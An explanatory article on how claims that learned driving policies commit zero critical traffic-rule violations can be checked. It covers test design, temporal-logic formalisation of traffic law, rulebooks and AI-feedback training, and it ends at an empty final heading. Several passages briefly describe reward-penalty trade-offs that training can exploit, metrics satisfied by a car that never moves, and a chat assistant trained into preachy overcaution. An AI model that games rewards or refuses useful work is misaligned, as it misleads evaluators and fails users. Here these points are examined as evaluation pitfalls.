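# Verifying claims that a learned driving policy never breaks critical safety rules

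## What a claim of zero violations says

A driving policy is the function that turns what a vehicle senses into steering, throttle and braking. Engineers used to build it as a chain of hand-designed modules that detected other road users, predicted where they would go, and planned a path around them. A learned driving policy replaces most or all of that chain with a neural network trained on data. Nobody can tell by inspecting the network whether it will give way to a pedestrian, so developers run it and publish how often it broke a rule. Some report zero violations of critical rules, meaning rules that can directly endanger a person when broken.

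### Driving policies and their training

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls a system end-to-end when its developers optimise the whole mapping from inputs to driving as one learned policy. The inputs can include camera images, laser and radar returns, a map, the car's own speed and a route command such as "turn left". The output is sometimes steering and throttle, but more often a short planned path, which a conventional controller converts into steering and braking. Vision-language-action models, a newer design, also take text instructions, and some of them output an explanation along with the path. According to *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues), developers usually train these models to copy expert drives, then refine them by reinforcement learning.

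The copying step is imitation learning. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, developers record an expert (a person, or a program with full knowledge of a simulated world) and train the network to produce the expert's action when given the expert's view. This procedure includes no traffic rules. The policy learns a rule only to the extent that the recorded drivers followed it, and did so often enough for training to pick up the pattern. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) counts poor driving in the demonstrations and the rarity of critical events among the method's structural limits.

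*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) scored a policy against the UK Highway Code after imitation learning alone. The policy kept a safe following distance in 75 to 87 per cent of cases, depending on the scenario. It complied with the safe-speed rule 43.6 per cent of the time in one scenario, and never when it had to slow down for a pedestrian or a child. The expert demonstrations did not always comply either.

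Imitation also leaves a policy unprepared for its own mistakes. Training measures error in situations that the expert reached. When the policy drives, small errors carry it into situations that the expert never demonstrated, where it makes more errors. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026; CARLA is a widely used driving simulator) concludes that low error on held-out recordings is necessary for good driving but is not sufficient evidence of it.

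In reinforcement learning, the policy drives, usually in simulation, while a program awards points for what happens. Training then shifts the policy towards actions that earn more points over the whole drive. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes imitation as minimising error against an expert over the expert's distribution of situations, and reinforcement learning as maximising the sum of rewards over situations that the policy's own actions bring about. The reward can include a rule directly, by deducting points when the policy breaks it. In the simulator *TerraZero* (2026), every violation of the main driving rules reduces the reward and also counts in the evaluation metrics.

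Deducting reward for a violation discourages it but does not rule it out. If breaking the rule gains more reward elsewhere than the deduction removes, training favours breaking it. If the same program computes both the training penalty and the test result, a violation it cannot detect is neither penalised in training nor counted in the test.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test gives the policy recorded scenes that its actions cannot change, while a closed-loop test lets the policy drive in a scene that responds to its actions. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) note in *Comfortably Stuck* that open-loop testing takes few resources and needs no simulator, but never exposes a policy to the consequences of its own actions.

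Testing a policy on recorded human driving can hide late braking at a crossing. Suppose the human began to brake 30 metres before the crossing. Every later frame then shows a car that is already slowing. If the policy would have braked a second too late, the test doesn't show the result, because the car's position and speed always come from the recording.

*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models plan ordinary 90-degree turns with how well they drive them. On NAVSIM, a popular benchmark that takes a recorded moment and scores a policy's plan for the next four seconds, four leading models planned 86 to 95 per cent of turns successfully under a strict criterion. When the same models drove turns themselves, in simulators reconstructed from real recordings, they passed between 9 and 68 per cent, even under a relaxed criterion. Small errors caused many of the failures.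 Rotating the car by 4 degrees at the junction entry made the three models tested fail roughly a fifth to a third of the turns they otherwise completed, while shifting it sideways by 5 centimetres had almost no effect.

Training can close part of the gap. The same team retrained 5 per cent of the parameters in an open-source lane-keeping model. Training on recorded drives raised its pass rate on one simulator from 19 to 51 per cent, and further training on situations the model had driven itself into raised it to 76 per cent.

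Some open-loop scores do predict closed-loop performance. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published results for eight systems and found a rank correlation of 0.90 between NAVSIM's overall score and a closed-loop benchmark. For NAVSIM's collision component alone, the correlation was 0.45. That low figure is only weak evidence against the collision component, because the sample is small, seven of the eight systems scored above 98 out of 100 on collisions, and the closed-loop score also rewards finishing the route. Still, a near-perfect open-loop collision score did little to identify the systems that drove well.

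### The parts of a claim

Suppose a developer announces zero failures to yield at pedestrian crossings. This might mean that version 3.1 of the policy approached a marked crossing 400 times in a closed-loop simulator, in dry daylight, on streets with a 50 km/h limit. A pedestrian was on the crossing in 25 of those approaches. A program that flags any car moving faster than 2 metres per second near an occupied crossing flagged none of those 25.

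A complete claim of zero violations includes the rule, the checker (the program, AI model or person that decides whether the rule applied and whether the car broke it), the operating conditions, the amount of driving covered, the number of violations and the software version. Changing any of these changes the claim, even if it still includes the word "zero".

The developer's rule covers people on the crossing. If the law also protects people waiting at the kerb, the car may have driven past a dozen of them without a recorded violation. A clean record on one rule also doesn't imply a clean record on a similar one. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) found that LMDrive committed no stop-sign violations on one set of simulated routes but 2.89 traffic-light violations per kilometre on another. Transfuser showed nearly the opposite pattern, with 0.0 to 0.21 traffic-light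 violations per kilometre across four sets of routes and up to 1.54 stop-sign violations per kilometre.

The checker's threshold of 2 metres per second comes from a real rulebook. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) defines a crossing violation as driving faster than 2 metres per second near a crossing while a pedestrian is in it. Under that definition, a car can roll through in front of a pedestrian at a fast walking pace without committing a violation. If the rule required a full stop, some of the 25 clean approaches might become violations even though the car drove exactly as before. The record could also change if the program, which knows every position in the simulator, were replaced with a camera-based model. If that model overlooked a pedestrian behind a van, the approach would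 not be recorded at all.

The count applies only to operating conditions like those tested. The 25 daylight approaches don't support the same claim about rainy nights unless someone can give a reason why darkness and wet roads make no difference.

Exposure is the number of independent occasions on which the rule applied and the car could have broken it. Here that is 25, and an announcement that mentions only the 400 approaches inflates it sixteenfold. The compliance scores of Hajieghrary and colleagues have the same property, as they point out themselves. Their formula is

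compliance = 100 × (1 − violating moments ÷ all moments in the drive),

and "all moments" includes those at which the rule did not apply. Their drives last about 18.7 seconds, sampled ten times a second, which makes 187 moments. A car that broke the crossing rule at every one of the 10 moments when it applied would still score about 95. (They use the score to compare two drivers on the same scenes, where this does little harm. As an absolute safety rate it would mislead.)

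The occasions must also be independent, and replaying five scenes identically five times each does not produce 25 independent occasions. Replays from slightly different starting positions provide more evidence, because small differences can change the outcome. For most of the models that Gao and colleagues tested, 23 to 41 per cent of turns ended in a pass from some starting positions and a failure from others. A policy can also reduce the number of occasions by failing to reach the place where the rule applies. On one of the three simulators that Gao and colleagues used, the released models failed to reach 16 to 40 per cent of the turns.

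The count depends on what the developer leaves out. Suppose there were three more approaches in which the pedestrian stepped out late and the car did not yield, and the developer excluded them as unavoidable. With those included, the result would be 3 violations in 28 approaches. Exclusions can be legitimate. Gao and colleagues wanted to measure only turning, so they excluded turns that ended in a collision caused by another vehicle, and they let a car pass the test even if it ran a red light. Their pass rate is a sound measure of turning, but it is useless for judging whether the car drives lawfully.

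The claim also has to specify the software version. If the developer retrains the policy for smoother braking and releases version 3.2, the 25 approaches were driven by the previous version. The version has to cover everything else that affects the controls, including the test software. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that the default controller in Bench2Drive, the dominant closed-loop benchmark for end-to-end driving, often replaces a model's steering with steering towards the next point on the route. When they switched this off on a ten-route subset, the driving score of one much-cited model, UniAD, fell from 53.42 to 19.76 and its success rate fell to zero, so the controller had been doing a large share of UniAD's reported driving. The results for another model, VAD, barely changed.

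### Four meanings of zero

With all six parts written down, the number itself can still stand for different things.

A claim of zero violations may mean only that nobody saw a violation in the sample. Seeing none in 25 approaches is compatible with a fairly bad policy, since one that fails to yield 1 time in 20 would produce that result about 28 per cent of the time if the approaches are independent.

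A developer may instead mean that the true violation rate is below some figure. This claim covers future approaches, and it needs an upper confidence bound, which is the highest true rate compatible with the count at a stated confidence level. For 0 violations in 25 approaches, the bound is about 11 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. More testing without violations lowers the bound, but no finite test brings it to zero.

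Other zeros are guaranteed by how violations are defined. In the rulebook of Hajieghrary and colleagues, one rule penalises straying from the path that a human driver recorded. A policy that replays the recording never breaks this rule, however badly the human drove. Two further rules, on turn signals and lane selection, are placeholders that no car can violate, so both drivers in the comparison scored 100 on them. The second version of NAVSIM, as Wang and colleagues explain, waives the penalty for a violation if the human driver in the recording committed one too, presumably because some recorded violations are checker errors or manoeuvres that any driver would make. In the crossing example, the same waiver would mean that a policy that copies a human's failure to yield is not penalised in the scenes where the human failed to yield.

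Finally, a proof may rule out violations in every case that its stated assumptions cover. Engineers call this a formal guarantee. Building rules into a planner does not by itself provide one. The planner of Hajieghrary and colleagues, which is an optimisation program and not a neural network, has hard limits on speed, steering and acceleration. But it treats collision avoidance as a very heavily weighted preference, which it relaxed on about 2.5 per cent of steps, and they say that its compliance is not a formal safety guarantee.

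A sentence such as "the policy never fails to yield" fits all four meanings, and a reader will tend to hear the proof.

### Keeping the rules and being safe

A vehicle can follow every rule on a developer's list and still crash. It may stop correctly for a pedestrian and be hit from behind, or be driving under the speed limit when a child runs out between parked cars. The list may also omit the relevant danger. In the turns that Gao and colleagues tested, 38 to 48 per cent of the released models' failures ended off the road, and a checker for crossings and red lights would have recorded none of these.

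Standing still is the extreme case. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that Bench2Drive's comfort score correlated at 0.97 with the time a car spent stationary, because a stopped car satisfies every comfort threshold. A stopped car also never fails to yield, even if it has stopped dangerously in the middle of a fast road.

Breaking a rule can be safer than following it. A car that briefly crosses a lane line to get around a stopped obstacle violates a rule, but most people would want it to. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025) attaches penalties to breaking traffic norms, so that a planning program can accept some non-compliance when the stakes are high. Wongpiromsarn, whose work Iowa State University has described, instead ranks the rules so that a machine that must break one can choose the least harmful violation.

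A violation still counts when it doesn't cause a crash. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a national competition in China in which 20 automated vehicles drove on real roads among virtual traffic, while an on-board monitor checked their paths against traffic law. The violations suggested that many of the systems represent other road users as physical objects to avoid, with no explicit record of who has legal priority. Such a car might pass a metre in front of a pedestrian who has the right of way without hitting them. That should be counted as a failure to yield, even though there was no collision, because the same manoeuvre could hit a pedestrian who was walking faster.

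## Turning traffic law into rules a machine can check

A program can count violations only if someone has defined them precisely, which traffic law seldom does. Courts have to judge cases on incomplete evidence, so legislators leave them room for interpretation. German law, for example, tells drivers to keep a distance that is generally large enough to stop behind the vehicle ahead even if it brakes suddenly. A human driver can follow this rule as written, but a program needs a distance in metres and a precise definition of the exceptions that "generally" allows.

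### From a sentence of law to a formula

In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues translated German motorway rules into logical formulas in four steps. For each rule, they gathered the national regulation, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and court decisions. They combined these into a precise sentence in ordinary language, stating when the rule applies, so that lawyers could check it. They then extracted predicates from that sentence, which are statements about the traffic scene that are true or false at a given moment, such as "the other vehicle is in the same lane". Finally, they joined the predicates in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must hold at some time or at all times.

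Slightly simplified, their rule on following distance is

G( same lane ∧ in front ∧ ¬recent cut-in ⇒ safe distance )

G means "at every moment", ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and ⇒ means "implies". Everything before the arrow is the activating condition, and the rule applies only when that condition is true. A driver who cuts in can make the gap unsafe through no fault of the car behind, so the cut-in predicate allows that car 3 seconds from the start of the cut-in to restore the gap.

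"Safe distance" still needs a threshold, which the team calculates from braking physics:

safe distance = v² ÷ 2a − v₁² ÷ 2a₁ + v × t

Here v is the car's speed, a its hardest braking and t its reaction time, while v₁ and a₁ are the speed and hardest braking of the vehicle ahead. The team set a to 10 m/s², a₁ to 10.5 m/s² and t to 0.3 seconds. If both vehicles travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the safe distance is 45 − 42.9 + 9, or about 11 metres. With a reaction time of 1 second, it would be about 32 metres. A car following at 20 metres therefore complies with the rule if t is 0.3 seconds but breaks it if t is 1 second, and the sentence in the statute does not determine which value is right.

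The team ran its formulas on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles, most of them from German motorways. Only 62.92 per cent of the vehicles kept the safe distance, and 36.56 per cent obeyed every rule evaluated. Every vehicle complied with the rule on leaving a lane free for emergency vehicles in slow traffic, because the recordings contained no situation in which it applied. An implication is true whenever its activating condition is false, so a car that never encounters that condition satisfies the formula. Measuring exposure to a rule requires a separate count of how often its activating condition was true.

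### Measuring the margin

In the motorway study, each predicate is either true or false. Signal temporal logic requires every predicate to compare a number with zero (Lin, Xing and colleagues, 2024, *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis*). For example, "the car keeps a safe distance" becomes "the gap minus the safe distance is greater than zero".

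That number makes it possible to calculate a robustness score, which is positive when the car keeps the rule and negative when it breaks it. The size of the score is the margin. Writing ρ for the score, the main cases are:

- ρ(¬A) = −ρ(A)
- ρ(A ∧ B) = the smaller of ρ(A) and ρ(B)
- ρ(A ∨ B) = the larger of ρ(A) and ρ(B), where ∨ means "or"
- ρ(G A) = the smallest value of ρ(A) at any moment

Suppose the safe distance is 11 metres and a car follows at 15, then 12, then 9 metres. The scores at those moments are +4, +1 and −2. The score for the whole drive is the lowest of these, −2, however high the others are.

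The robustness score is useful in training because it reflects how far a car misses the safe distance, whereas a simple penalty is the same for 10 centimetres as for 10 metres. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Mair and colleagues, 2025) uses robustness as the reward for a neural network that learns to predict violations. A conventional planner then uses the network's estimates to help choose the car's path. The predictions are meant to give earlier warning, since a planner that looks 2 seconds ahead usually can't prevent a violation due in 2.1 seconds.

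A weakness of robustness is that it depends on the choice of units when a rule mixes different quantities. For example, whether 4 metres or 0.1 metres per second counts as smaller depends on the units used. Someone has to choose a scale for each predicate, and that choice can affect which near-violation looks worst.

### Stopping for a school bus

School buses in the United States carry a stop sign on an arm that swings out while children get on or off. A law might say, "A driver shall stop before reaching a school bus while its stop arm is out," though actual statutes differ in their wording.

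The rule needs a few predicates. Let d be the distance in metres from the car's front bumper to the bus, where d becomes negative once the car starts to pass.

- *arm*: the stop arm is out.
- *short*: d > 0, so the car has not reached the bus.
- *begin*: the car is short of the bus and within 50 metres of it with the arm out, and a moment ago this was not yet so.
- *stood*: for the past 3 seconds the arm has been out and the car's speed has been below 0.1 metres per second.

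The 3 seconds and the 0.1 metres per second come from a German stop-sign rule in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff. The 50 metres is an arbitrary choice for this example.

One more symbol is necessary. A U B, read "A until B", means that A must stay true until B becomes true. The law can now be written in two ways:

Stop once: G( begin ⇒ ( short U ( stood ∨ ¬arm ) ) )

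Stay stopped: G( begin ⇒ ( short U ¬arm ) )

The two formulas differ only in what allows the driver to go. In the first, "while its stop arm is out" sets when the duty to stop arises, so a driver who has made a proper stop may go even with the arm still out, as at a stop sign. In the second, the same words set how long the stop must last, so the driver has to wait until the arm is retracted.

| What the car does | Stop once | Stay stopped |
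|---|---|---|
| Passes the bus without stopping, arm out | Violation | Violation |
| Stops for 4 seconds, then passes, arm still out | No violation | Violation |
| Waits until the arm goes in | No violation | No violation |

The purpose of the law favours the second reading, since a child may cross at any time while the arm is out. A statute can remove the doubt by specifying when the driver may move off. But an engineer who adapted an existing stop-sign formula would get the first reading, and under that rule a car that paused at every bus and then drove past the children would record zero violations. The difference matters in practice, because US regulators have investigated how Waymo's robotaxis behave around stopped school buses.

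The robustness scores differ too. Suppose the car stops 6 metres short, drives on after 4 seconds, and is 60 metres past the bus when the arm goes in. If *arm* is treated as simply true or false, the part after the arrow scores −60 under "stay stopped" and +0.1 under "stop once". The +0.1 is the highest score a stationary car can get, because the threshold is 0.1 metres per second and speed can't fall below zero, so it doesn't indicate a near violation.

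Both formulas also need changes before use. If the arm comes out when the car is 10 metres away at 50 km/h, the car can't stop in time, yet both formulas record a violation. The rule for yellow lights by Maierhofer and colleagues deals with the same problem by applying only if the car can stop before the junction without braking harder than 4 m/s². Stopping from 50 km/h at that rate takes about 24 metres. In its strict sense, "until" also requires the arm to go in eventually, so a car still waiting correctly when the recording stops would fail. The designer has to decide how to treat recordings that end before the arm goes in.

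Such choices affect the results even for a familiar rule like the stop sign. About 90 per cent of the recorded drivers in the intersection study complied with it. Most of the rest rolled through slowly or stopped on or just beyond the line. The formula also requires the 3-second stop to be within 1 metre of the line, so a driver who waited 2 metres back and then drove across would fail it.

### Words the law leaves open

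Some legal terms cannot be reduced to a threshold. Lukas Westhofen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center worked with a car manufacturer, a law firm and a software company to formalise German motorway law, and they describe the attempt in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (edited by Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer, 2023). They identified more than 160 relevant rules and formalised 111. These rules needed over 600 terms, and the team could not fully define just under 60 of them. Because many rules share terms, this left 38 per cent of the formalised rules incomplete.

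They solved this by writing each rule twice. One version is true only if the car has certainly complied, the other only if it has certainly broken the rule. The distance rule includes the word "generally", so they treat vehicles in a convoy as an exception. They count a short gap as a certain violation only above 10 metres per second, since cars just moving off in a queue may also be excused. If a car outside any convoy follows too closely at 8 metres per second, neither version is true.

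This matters for a claim of zero violations, because "no certain violations" is a much weaker result than "certain compliance every time". The difference is the number of undecided cases, which a developer hides by publishing only the first figure.

The meaning of a term can also change as it passes from lawyers to engineers. Westhofen and colleagues give the example of "vehicle". An engineer may train the car's detector on wheeled road vehicles, while the lawyer means a wider class. The formula is then correct, but the car may behave unlawfully near a tram because the detector may not recognise it as a vehicle.

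A formula may also be stricter than the law. German law forbids overtaking where a sign says so. Huang and colleagues turned this into a requirement to be in the rightmost lane wherever the sign applies, which is easier to check. A car that stays in the left lane without overtaking anyone breaks their formula but not the ban. Such strictness is a safer error than leniency because it makes zero violations harder to achieve, but it may also train a policy to change lanes unnecessarily.

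### Ranking the rules

Rules can conflict, as when a car comes upon an obstacle too late to stop and can avoid it only by crossing a double solid line. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) handles such conflicts with a rulebook, a set of rules ranked by priority. Each rule gives every possible outcome a violation score, where zero means full compliance. A speed rule might multiply the time spent above the limit by the largest excess, so that a car forced to speed would exceed the limit only briefly and only slightly.

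One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, it breaks a higher-ranked rule less badly. Hitting the obstacle has a violation score of 1 on the collision rule and 0 on the line rule, while swerving has scores of 0 and 1. Swerving breaks the line rule more badly but the higher-ranked collision rule less badly, so the car crosses the line.

The answer changes if a car is coming the other way in the other lane. Censi and colleagues then split the collision rule in two and rank avoiding collisions for which the car would be at fault above avoiding those that others cause. Under that ranking, the car stays in its lane and hits the obstacle.

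Ranking the rules prevents small gains in comfort or speed from adding up to outweigh a collision, as they can when a planner sums weighted penalties. However, a car that follows ranked rules will break a lower rule as badly as necessary for even a tiny improvement on a higher one. Every available outcome may also break the top rule, in which case the planner chooses the least bad violation, so it can follow its rulebook perfectly and still break the top rule.

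### Which rules are critical, and who decides

Whether a rule is critical often depends on the situation. For example, crossing a double line can kill someone on a blind bend but endangers nobody on an empty straight road.

Huang and colleagues ranked three motorway rules, with safe distance first because it prevents collisions, the overtaking ban second because it prevents dangerous manoeuvres, and the rule against driving faster than traffic to the left last because they consider it mainly a matter of traffic efficiency. Someone who worries about drivers moving right without expecting a faster car there might reverse the last two. The ranking is a judgement about danger and doesn't follow from the formulas.

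Censi and colleagues think that priorities should ideally come from national regulation after public debate, with developers settling whatever the regulation leaves open. An outside body should be involved because a developer that chooses its own list of critical rules after seeing the test results can leave out the rules its car broke. Where no regulator has set a list, the developer can at least fix one before testing.

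### When obeying is the wrong choice

A driver stopped at a red light may have to edge over the line to let an ambulance through. In *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, Sartor and Wyner use this example, and that of a car mounting the pavement, to argue that strict obedience can be dangerous. They also argue that nobody can list all such exceptions in advance. Their framework encodes parts of the UK Highway Code as logic rules, but lets the car break a rule and record the reason. A detector such as a red-light camera registers only the act. A separate program, the validator, then decides whether the circumstances excuse the violation, as a police officer or judge would.

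D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, want the conditions fixed beforehand. They start from the necessity defence in US law, under which a defendant admits breaking a rule but shows that no reasonable alternative would have prevented a greater harm. From this they derive four conditions, all of which must hold before a car may set the traffic code aside:

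- Breaking the rule is necessary to avoid an imminent collision or make it less severe.
- The car cannot avoid the collision while obeying the rules.
- The car predicts that obeying would cause greater harm.
- The action does not breach the duty of care that the car owes to another road user.

Otherwise the car should obey every explicit rule, even one that most people ignore, such as an absolute speed limit. D'Amato and colleagues point out that the law offers no clear defence for breaking an unambiguous rule in ordinary driving. They add that if automated cars comply strictly, legislators can change how the cars drive by changing the traffic code, which gives them more control than they have over human drivers. A developer who thinks a rule is pointless should raise that with the regulator.

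The four conditions are general tests, so they avoid much of the objection that no list of exceptions can be complete. They let a car swerve over a double line to avoid a crash, as long as it doesn't swerve into someone else. But the two approaches disagree about the ambulance. The four conditions don't cover that case because no collision is imminent, so the car would have to stay where it is unless the local traffic code has its own exception.

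Conditions written in advance have a clear advantage for counting violations, because a validator who can excuse violations afterwards on open-ended grounds can reduce almost any count to zero. Written conditions restrict this but still rely on predictions. The claim that greater harm would have followed is about something that did not happen, and the car's own software supplies the estimate. Cases like the ambulance are a reason to write more exceptions into the rules, and to count every excused violation separately so that others can examine the excuse.

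### Language models that read the law

Experts take a long time to write formulas by hand and have to revise them whenever the law changes. Researchers have therefore tried language models. The review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) describes TR2MTL, a system in which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 translate German and Vienna Convention rules into temporal logic.

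*Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, which reported the test of 20 automated vehicles in China described earlier, also gives detailed results on interpreting the law itself. The researchers divided Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to label the situations in which each one applies, using 227 tags such as "T-intersection".

Without further training, the model found 95.6 per cent of the correct tags, but only 19.3 per cent of the tags it assigned were correct. It often tagged a provision that mentioned traffic lights with "intersection" or "crosswalk" when the text named neither, probably because the three tend to occur together on real roads. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of assigned tags that were correct to 87.3 per cent, but the model then found only 39.0 per cent of the correct tags. The team's method, which learns a short prompt for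 each tag and leaves the model unchanged, found 95.3 per cent of the correct tags, and 76.3 per cent of the tags it assigned were correct.

The remaining errors matter because the system retrieves a provision only if the scene has all of that provision's tags. If a rule about traffic lights wrongly carries the tag "intersection", the system will not retrieve it at a signalled crossing in the middle of a street. A monitor that relied on the system would miss any violation of that rule there.

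The team next asked what a car must and must not do in 896 combinations of road features, and compared the answers with requirements that people had derived by hand. On a scale of word overlap from 0 to 1, its method scored 0.733 for obligations and 0.772 for prohibitions, while the best of the alternatives scored 0.364 and 0.390. The model did well on questions from the driving licence exam, but without help it could not apply the law to a scene and scored only 0.234 and 0.152. Stronger models might do better. Word overlap is also a crude measure here, since dropping a single "not" reverses a requirement but hardly changes the score.

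In the road test, the resulting monitor found that more than half of the 20 systems failed to yield to someone with priority and 85 per cent crossed lane markings illegally. Experts confirmed these results.

*Driving with Regulation* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses legal texts instead of formulas. Its system, DriveReg, retrieves passages from local laws, driving manuals and court cases, and a language model then classifies each action open to the car as legal or illegal. On written scenarios set in Boston, Singapore and Los Angeles, it classified 98 per cent of actions correctly in ordinary cases and 99 per cent in hard cases, such as handling a school bus at a junction with broken signals. Because the scenarios were given as text, the model did not have to detect the bus. The accuracy figure also counts calling a legal action illegal the same as calling an illegal action legal, though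 only the second error lets a violation through.

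## Training a driving policy on written rules through AI feedback

DriveReg judges each action while the car is driving. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes a system by Han and colleagues that does the same. It retrieves the traffic rules for the scene and removes from the planner's list any manoeuvre that would break them. Such judgements can also be used in training to change the policy itself, so that the car can later drive without the judge. This is AI feedback, in which one AI model's scores or preferences replace human labels for training another model. The best-known version began with chat assistants.

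### Constitutional AI in chat models

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained an AI assistant to avoid harmful answers without human labels for harm. In place of those labels, people supplied only a short list of written principles, called a constitution, and a few examples of how to apply them.

Training had two stages. In the first, the team gave a helpful model about 183,000 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. After each answer, the team drew one of 16 principles at random and told the model to criticise its answer using that principle, then rewrite it. They repeated this four times per prompt and trained a language model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

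In the second stage, the model from the first stage wrote two answers to each prompt, and a separate feedback model used a randomly drawn principle to choose the less harmful one. A preference model learned to score answers from these choices and about 135,000 human judgements of helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then shifted the assistant towards higher-scoring answers. Crowdworkers who compared the models found this assistant less harmful than assistants trained on human feedback, and not much less helpful.

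The procedure never counts how often the assistant breaks a given principle. The feedback model only compares answers, and the main evaluation only ranks models against each other, so even complete success would not support a claim of zero violations.

The team also deliberately kept the feedback mild. When the feedback model reasoned step by step, it gave probabilities close to 0 or 100 per cent for every choice, and the assistant trained on those choices gave more extreme answers. Limiting the probabilities to between 40 and 60 per cent improved the assistant's behaviour. It also meant that even when one answer plainly broke a rule, the label could give the other answer a preference of at most 60 per cent.

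Too much training on this feedback made the assistant preachy, and it told users they were "valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most of the hostile prompts. Bai and colleagues point out that an assistant that always answered "I don't know" would be harmless but useless, much like a car that never fails to yield because it never moves. The training uses human judgements of helpfulness to prevent this.

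Anthropic has since moved away from a list of standalone principles. The constitution it published in January 2026 explains the reasons behind the behaviour it asks for and keeps a few absolute prohibitions, called hard constraints. Its model Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs might not always follow the constitution. According to Semafor's *Anthropic's AI 'constitution' shows early promise in regulating models' behavior, researchers say* (2026), researchers split the document into 205 rules and found that newer models trained on it were much less likely to break them than older ones, though nobody involved presents the violation rate as zero.

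### From answers to trajectories

A driving policy outputs a trajectory, which is a planned path with timing. A feedback model can compare two chat answers from the text alone, but it can't judge a trajectory from the numbers alone, because whether the trajectory is acceptable depends on where the kerb is, whether a pedestrian is about to step out and what the car behind will do. The model also needs a picture of the scene and some estimate of what would happen next.

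Drawing a principle at random also stops working, because a traffic rule applies only in particular scenes, whereas most general principles about harm are at least somewhat relevant to most harmful prompts. A random draw could pick the rule on zebra crossings for an empty motorway, which would make the comparison meaningless. A driving system has to determine which rules apply before it can check whether a trajectory follows them.

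Strictly speaking, training a driving policy on a constitution requires a written list of principles, an AI model that compares trajectories against them, and training that changes the policy to fit the results. No published driving policy appears to combine all three, although a company could have trained one without describing it. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (April 2026) lists building explicit legal requirements into end-to-end models, perhaps through further training, as future work. Researchers have published partial versions, which differ mainly in how much they leave to the AI model.

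### A vision-language model as the judge

*VL-DPO* (Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, mostly at Waymo, 2026) leaves the whole judgement to the AI model and gives it no written principles. The driving policy proposes 12 paths for the next 5 seconds. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model from Google, then receives a short sequence of camera images, the car's speed and route, and a top-down drawing of each path. Following the prompt, it describes the scene, lists the important objects, predicts their movements and names the hazards before picking one path. Pairing that path with each of the other 11 gives 11 preferences.

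The team trains on these pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate preference model. For each pair, training reduces

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(π(w) ÷ π₀(w)) − log(π(l) ÷ π₀(l)) ] )

Here w is the preferred path and l is the other one. π is the probability the policy now assigns to a path, and π₀ is the probability it assigned before this training. β controls how far the policy may move from its starting point, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the policy makes w more likely relative to l.

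The formula does not account for how much worse l is. If the judge rejects one path for braking a little roughly and another for hitting a pedestrian, both pairs get the same label.

Xu and colleagues measured success by how closely the policy's path matched paths that people had rated from 0 to 10. The original policy scored 7.29. Training it to imitate the best-rated human path raised the score to 7.84, and adding the AI preferences raised it to 8.16. Using pairs built from human ratings instead of the AI preferences gave 8.01, perhaps because there were at most 3 of these pairs per scene. AI feedback can evidently replace human preferences in this setting, though without the imitation step it raised the original score only to 7.44.

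None of those scores measures whether the policy follows a rule. In one of the team's illustrations, a jaywalking pedestrian has nearly finished crossing. The earlier models hold back, while the policy trained on AI preferences drives on more efficiently, which the team presents as better understanding of the situation. Many drivers would do the same. But if a rule required the car to wait until the pedestrian had left the road, the training would have made the policy worse at following it.

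Unlike *VL-DPO*, *ROAD* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses written law, but it applies the law only after a crash. The team used a language model to extract from Chinese traffic law the standards for assigning blame and the facts that each standard depends on. When the car crashes in simulation, a vision-language model identifies the type of scene from an image and answers questions about the relevant facts. A language model then applies the standard and decides how responsible the car was. During reinforcement learning, a small image classifier trained on such decisions assigns responsibility instead, because calling large models throughout training would be expensive.

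The usual crash penalty in Chen and colleagues' simulator is 20 points. They multiply it by 1 if the car bears primary responsibility, 0.5 if responsibility is shared and 0 if the car's responsibility is secondary. A crash that was partly the car's fault can therefore carry no crash penalty. Cutting in front of a pedestrian and narrowly missing them also carries no crash penalty. The method may well reduce blameworthy crashes, as the team reports, but it gives the policy no direct incentive to yield.

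A judge can also learn from human choices. *DriveCritic* (2025) trains a vision-language model to choose between two trajectories as people do, for use in evaluation. People preferred the human driver's path in 91.7 per cent of pairs where staying in lane conflicted with making progress, but in 60.4 per cent of pairs where the paths differed only in progress. A judge trained on such choices has a clear pattern to learn in the first case and a weak one in the second, and it has no written rule that an outsider could inspect in either case.

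### Robot constitutions and Waymo's Critic

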